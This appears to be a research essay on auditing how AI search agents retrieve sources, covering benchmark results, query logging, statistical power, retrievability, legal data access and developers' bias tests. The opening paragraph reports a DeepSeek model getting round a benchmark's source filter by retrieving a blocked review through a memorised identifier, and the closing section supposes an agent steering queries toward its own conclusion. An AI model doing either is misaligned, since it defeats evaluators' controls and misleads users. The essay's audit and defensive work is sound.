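Agents could score well by finding the Cochrane review and copying its conclusion, so the team blocked pages from Cochrane and results published after the review. This lowered the best score, set by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, from 0.508 to 0.337. One DeepSeek model got around the filter by using a memorised identifier to retrieve a blocked review from another database, and the team then closed the loophole. In a September 2026 round with 185 reviews and newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. In the same evaluation, 100 of the review authors' own conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring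 method explains little of the agents' shortfall.

Across the original systems and settings, 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions contradicted the review at least once. The conclusions contained many facts, so at least one contradiction was likely. With the filter on, o3-deep-research stated about 30 facts per conclusion, and 6.3% of those facts contradicted the review.

Some of these contradictions can still be serious. For example, an agent wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The agent could have described the trials it named accurately and still contradicted the evidence as a whole, or the two conclusions may differ because the review covered more kinds of surgery.

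One-sided reading was probably not the main cause of the low scores. Jung and colleagues examined 20 agent logs and found synthesis failures, such as overstated certainty or invented statistics, in 18 and retrieval or source-selection failures in six, so at least four logs had both. The sample is small, and the count may understate retrieval failures because a misused source is easier to spot than a study the agent never found. But Google's AI Overviews also contradicted the review in 56.3% of conclusions, although Google could have retrieved it.

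Researchers could separate the two problems by giving one copy of an agent all the studies included in a Cochrane review and letting another search for itself. If both scored equally badly, better search would not help much. If the first did much better, the researchers could test whether one-sided reading was responsible by giving a third copy the same number of studies as the second had read, chosen at random from the review.

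## What an audit of the retrieval layer needs

An audit of the retrieval layer should show whether an agent's answers lean in one direction and which step of the search causes it. Researchers can run a full audit on an agent they control, because they can see every step and change the search results. On a commercial product such as ChatGPT, they can run only parts of the audit and may not have permission to collect the search results they need.

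### Questions and a baseline

Auditors should choose all their questions before they see any results, so that they can't keep only the questions that show the bias they expected. A good set covers several topics and includes some questions from real users. It also needs different wordings of the same question, because agents may copy a user's assumption into their search queries. "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" and "Is it a myth that minimum wages cost jobs?" could lead an agent to different pages.

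The auditor also has to fix the baseline in advance, because every useful ranking favours something and can be called biased only relative to a standard. The baseline could be the studies in a systematic review for a medical question, or all the outlets that reported on a local event. Where reasonable people would choose different baselines, the auditor can report the result under each. The candidate pool should come from several search providers and other sources, such as library catalogues, so that it does not have the same gaps as a single index.

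### A record of every search

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Each query | The model may have narrowed the search before the provider ranked anything |
| Each result list, in order, with its snippets | This is what the agent could have opened |
| Each page opened, and the text the tool delivered | The tool may have dropped the relevant passage |
| The stopping point | The agent may have stopped before reaching the other side |
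| The answer and its citations | The agent may have left out evidence that it read |
| Date, location, model and search provider | Any of these can change the results |

An audit needs the search queries that the model sends, which are easy to overlook. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recovered these queries from the data that ChatGPT's servers send to the user's browser. They used 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and ran most of them 20 times per model. In the runs where they could see the queries, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, the two models searched only in English in 67.0% and 69.6% of runs, respectively. An auditor who typed the Chinese question into a search engine would study results that the model mostly never saw. A page that exists only in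 Chinese would be hard to find with English queries, even if it ranked highly for the Chinese question.

A model can also specify a source in its query. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on 30 of the questions, and it sent an average of 11.8 queries per run. In the first round of searching, 25.1% of its queries contained "site:", which restricts the results to one website. In later rounds, 54.7% did. If such a search returns only one newspaper's articles, the cause is the model's query, but an auditor who couldn't see the queries would probably blame the ranking.

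Developer interfaces, which let outside software send requests to a model, supply part of this record. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns the model's queries and a list of the sources they found. But one search call sends about four queries and returns a single combined list, so the auditor cannot see how a page ranked for each query. Google's interface returns the queries and the sources used, but no ranked list. All 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited in this test had appeared in its search results. If that holds generally, a page missing from the results will not be cited.

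### Finding the step that causes the lean

Suppose an auditor scores every page on several hundred policy questions from −1 to +1, according to which side its evidence supports. The table shows invented averages for each step.

| Documents | Average score | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool (the baseline) | 0.00 | |
| Returned by the searches | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Opened by the agent | +0.35 | +0.15 |
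| Cited in the answer | +0.40 | +0.05 |

Half of the final lean was present before the agent opened anything. Some of that half may come from the model's queries rather than from the search provider. To check, the auditor can send the same provider a fixed set of neutral queries. If the average of the returned pages falls from +0.20 to +0.05, the model's wording accounts for most of the lean at this step. If the average stays at +0.20 but a second provider returns a balanced set for the same queries, the likely cause is the first provider's index or ranking. Searching for the missing pages by their exact titles can help show which. A page that appears for its title but not for ordinary queries is in the index but ranks too low.

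The agent's choice of pages added another 0.15. The auditor can reverse every result list to find out how much of this came from position. Suppose the average of the opened pages then falls from +0.35 to +0.25. Averaging the two orders cancels the position effect and gives +0.30, so position added 0.05 in the original order and the other 0.10 had other causes. This assumes that reversing the list exactly reverses the position effect, which may not be true if the agent also changes its later queries.

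The remaining 0.10 could come from a source preference or from the pages' content. The auditor can test this by swapping the publishers' names and addresses while keeping the text the same. Another run with a fixed number of searches would show whether stopping early matters. All these comparisons should use the plain averages, because Xiao and colleagues' corrected estimate removes the differences the auditor wants to measure.

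Auditors can make these changes if they supply the search tool themselves, as Xiao and colleagues did with a public research agent, but they cannot reorder the results inside ChatGPT's app. A practical audit might therefore measure the lean in the public product and look for its cause in a version of the agent that the auditor controls. The conclusion about the cause would depend on how closely the two versions match.

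### Repeated runs and the number of questions

A single run of each question gives a poor picture of what an agent can find. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 40.8% of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 9.4% appeared in at least 14. The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant were 44.5% and 7.7%.

Repeated runs also show whether a difference between two conditions exceeds chance. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, ran each prompt three times in ChatGPT's public interface and three times through the developer interface. They then compared how often answers disagreed between the two interfaces with how often they disagreed between runs on the same interface. An auditor can use the same method to compare two search providers or two orders of results.

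The number of questions limits how small a lean the audit can detect. Suppose 100 questions leave an uncertainty of 9 percentage points either way. For a 95% interval, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the results from one question to the next, here about 46 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, cutting it from 9 points to 3 takes nine times as many questions, or about 900.

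Even with 900 questions, an audit would detect a true lean of 3 points only about half the time, because a lean of that size is no larger than the margin of error. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,840 questions. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per test for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, but they define "small" as about 10 points when accuracy is near 50%.

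More runs of the same questions are a poor substitute for more questions. Suppose the 46 points combine a standard deviation of 40 points between questions with one of 23 points between runs of the same question. The margin is then

margin = 1.96 × √[(40² + 23²/*r*) / *n*],

where *r* is the number of runs per question. An auditor who can afford 1,000 searches would get a margin of 8.0 points from 100 questions run ten times each, and 2.9 points from 1,000 questions run once. Two or three runs per question should usually be enough to estimate the random part.

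The full set of comparisons requires 21,600 searches if an auditor runs 900 questions three times for every combination of two providers, two orders and two sets of source names. An auditor who only wants to compare two orders may need fewer questions, because testing each question in both orders largely cancels the differences between questions.

### Retrievability

Auditors can measure a search engine's ranking without using an agent. Retrievability is a measure of how often a search engine returns a document near the top over many queries. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) gives the formula

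*r*(*d*) = Σ *o* × *f*,

where the sum runs over all queries, *o* is the weight of a query, and *f* is 1 if document *d* appears above a chosen cut-off and 0 otherwise. The weight there was the number of users who sent the query. For an audit of agents, it should be the number of times that agents send it.

Suppose an index holds four documents about the minimum wage: an employers' report, a newspaper article, a university study and a union report. The auditor sends five queries of equal weight and counts only the top two results for each.

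| Query | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| minimum wage job losses | Employers' report | Newspaper article |
| minimum wage employment studies | University study | Employers' report |
| effects of raising the minimum wage | Newspaper article | Employers' report |
| minimum wage small business | Employers' report | Newspaper article |
| minimum wage unemployment | Employers' report | University study |

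The employers' report has a retrievability of 5, the newspaper article 3, the university study 2 and the union report 0. With *N* documents in order from the least to the most retrievable, the Gini coefficient of these values is

*G* = Σ (2*i* − *N* − 1) × *r*ᵢ / (*N* × Σ *r*ᵢ).

The coefficient here is (−3 × 0 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 5) / (4 × 10) = 0.40. Another engine with values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 would have a coefficient of 0.10.

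A coefficient of 0.40 is close to the maximum for this example, even though it sounds moderate. Each query returns two different documents, so the most unequal outcome is for the same two to appear every time, which gives 0.50. Auditors should therefore compare coefficients only between engines tested on the same documents, queries and cut-off.

Differences between topics can also distort the coefficient. If many queries concern wages and few concern fisheries, documents about wages will be more retrievable even if the ranking treats the documents within each topic equally. *T-Retrievability* (2025) addresses this by measuring inequality within groups of related queries. Magnusson made a similar objection to pooling Google News results from every US county.

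Retrievability does not measure merit, so even an engine that returned documents at random would have a coefficient near zero. The coefficient also does not show which sources are favored, since it would still be 0.40 if the union and the employers swapped places. An auditor should therefore also report the average retrievability of each kind of source.

Outside auditors cannot list everything in Google's index, so they can measure retrievability only for pages they already know about. If they leave out pages that are not in the index, the result measures ranking bias without mixing in coverage bias.

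### The developer interface and the public product

Many audits use a developer interface because it is easier to automate and record than a chatbot's website. Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works for ChatGPT by collecting results for the same 80 questions from ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer interface and Google within three days. The table shows the share of ChatGPT's cited pages and websites that the developer interface and Google each returned, with GPT-5.3 first and GPT-5.5 second in each cell.

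| Alternative | Cited pages found | Cited websites found |
|---|---|---|
| Google, up to five pages of results | 9.4%, 6.4% | 26.1%, 22.8% |
| Pages cited through the developer interface | 12.3%, 13.0% | 23.3%, 23.9% |
| All pages retrieved through the developer interface | 22.9%, 22.5% | 38.3%, 38.1% |
| Google and all retrieved pages together | 28.3%, 26.2% | 50.3%, 48.7% |

An auditor who combined both alternatives would still miss nearly three-quarters of the pages ChatGPT cited and about half of the websites. An audit through the developer interface is therefore a more reliable guide to the websites ChatGPT uses than to the individual pages.

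These figures probably make the interfaces look more different than they are. ChatGPT retrieves different pages from run to run, and Jiang and colleagues report no comparison of one set of 20 ChatGPT runs with another. They also counted as cited some supporting pages that users do not see listed separately. *What Drives AI Citations?* included such a comparison, using 651 questions and a smaller model. The last 14 days of an earlier collection of ChatGPT answers included 59% of the pages that the developer interface cited. The collection repeated its own citations at a rate of 65%, so the developer interface matched the collected answers almost as closely as those answers matched one another.

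By the most similar measure in Jiang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT cited only 16.4% to 23.3% of the pages that the developer interface cited. The two studies used different models and questions, and it is unclear which difference matters more. Auditors should therefore compare ChatGPT's citations with the developer interface's on some of their own questions before relying on the developer interface.

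The gap between a chat product and the developer interface can be much larger when the two use different models. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared them on questions about mental health. ChatGPT averaged 22.0 citations per answer, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 3.8 through the developer interface, where it searched on only half of the requests. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites and GPT-5.4 mini cited 21. An auditor who used GPT-5.4 mini to represent ChatGPT would have found sources far more concentrated than those ChatGPT's users saw.

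Auditing the public product directly has its own problems. OpenAI withdrew two of the models Jiang and colleagues were studying before the study was finished. ChatGPT also switched two of their sessions to other models without warning, after 14 and 16 successful runs. The researchers could not see the queries in 261 of 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs. An auditor should check which model produced every answer and report how many records are incomplete.

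### Access to search results

An auditor who wants to rerun queries needs a search provider that permits it. Microsoft closed its Bing Search interface in August 2025 and directed developers to a service that feeds Bing results to an AI model. That service returns the model's answer with links instead of the raw results, so it cannot replace the old interface in an audit of ranking.

Google forbids automated searches without its permission. Some researchers instead buy copies of its results from other companies, as Jiang and colleagues did from SerpApi. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, accusing it of bypassing technical protections to copy search results. If Google wins, audits that rely on such companies could become harder to repeat. Other providers, such as Brave and Tavily, sell search results to developers, but an auditor should check whether their terms allow storing and publishing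 the results, because an audit is difficult for others to verify without its result lists.

The US antitrust case against Google is unlikely to help researchers directly. In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, and Google has appealed. The order is meant to help rival search engines and gives academics no right to the data. It could still help researchers indirectly if it leads to more independent search providers that auditors can compare.

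The EU-funded OpenWebSearch.eu is building an open web index that researchers can use. Because auditors can inspect such an index, they can tell whether a page is absent or just ranked low, and can try different rankings on the same pages. But the results would not show what Google or Bing had left out of their own indexes.

### Legal rights to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal right of access to data. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers to request internal data from search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules apply to ChatGPT from four months after its designation in August 2026. An approved researcher could ask for the queries, result lists and opened pages behind a sample of answers.

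Researchers' right to data covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections, public health or fundamental rights. A study of whether an agent prefers Booking.com to Expedia might not qualify. Companies can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, which would likely include a ranking formula. The rule doesn't cover smaller AI search systems, and it probably doesn't cover providers that sell search results only to developers. If an agent uses such a provider, the agent's developer might have to disclose the results it received, but the researcher would have no right to examine the provider's index.

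Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can request access through a developer interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. Outside researchers cannot use this power on their own initiative. It applies to models and does not clearly extend to another company's search index. The Digital Services Act is therefore more useful for studying the results an agent received, while the AI Act is more useful for studying what the agent's model did with them.

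### Developers' own tests and rules

Developers could run the whole audit themselves, since they hold the logs and control the search tool, but their main published tests of political bias do not include such an audit. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with scoring that penalises unequal coverage of different sides, among other faults. OpenAI left out web search because it "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". Its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias is therefore weak evidence about leans that come from search results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to the same evaluation and describes no test of which sources a search returns.

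Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared Claude's responses to requests from opposing political sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts and one response to each prompt. It does not mention web search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers search but reports only whether Claude used it. On more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Most of Claude's answers to such questions therefore depend on search results, but neither evaluation measured how balanced those results were. An even-handed model could still have passed on the Ballot Brief's recommendations if that site dominated its results.

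OpenAI and Anthropic both include rules about sources in the documents that set out how their models should behave. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to use reliable sources and to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It also forbids steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites and to treat instructions found in search results as information, not as commands.

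These rules are sensible but hard to follow without more detail. The passages do not explain how a model should recognise a reliable website, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made little use of outlets' reliability. A model also cannot weigh evidence that its searches never returned. A developer could make these rules easier to test by requiring an agent to search for the opposing view before answering a disputed question, or to tell the user when its sources all come from one side.

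OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of 596 prompts. The published set covers text-only interactions, and OpenAI planned to add tool use later. The company measures agents' behaviour with other, internal tests, so it may already check some of its rules about sources during web searches, but outsiders cannot tell from the published results.

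### Whether this is an alignment problem

One objection is that all this concerns ordinary search quality, not alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. If a search engine returns only employers' reports, a model that summarises them accurately is not misaligned. The remedy is a better search engine, which search companies already employ many people to build. Calling every bad search result an alignment failure would also make the term too broad to be useful. OpenAI similarly treats retrieval as a separate system, and excluded web search from its evaluation for that reason.

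The objection holds when all of the bias comes from the search provider. Inherited bias is not evidence that a model has bad goals, and retraining the model would be a poor way to fix it. But auditors can identify these cases only by examining the search step. The model decides whether to search, writes the queries, chooses which pages to open and judges which to believe. These decisions are part of the model's behaviour, and a test with search switched off cannot measure any of them.

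Ordinary measures of search quality might not detect one-sided results either, because they mostly assess whether each result is relevant to the query. Ten relevant, well-written reports that all find job losses could get a perfect score, even if the search left out ten equally good reports that found none. A user who relies on the agent's summary would then be misled in the way OpenAI's rule against selective omission is meant to prevent.

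Search can also change the results of safety tests. Encarnación and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety, and found that turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Some of the extra errors may have causes other than biased sources. Even so, a developer who tested the model only without search would have overestimated how well it performs with search.

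Mistaking the cause of an agent's bias could lead a developer to choose the wrong fix. If an agent repeatedly favours employers' reports because its search provider ranks them first, the developer might wrongly train the model to distrust them. After a change of provider, the agent would then be biased against those reports. If the agent is instead pursuing a conclusion of its own, replacing the search provider would leave that goal in place, and the agent could go on choosing queries and pages to support it.
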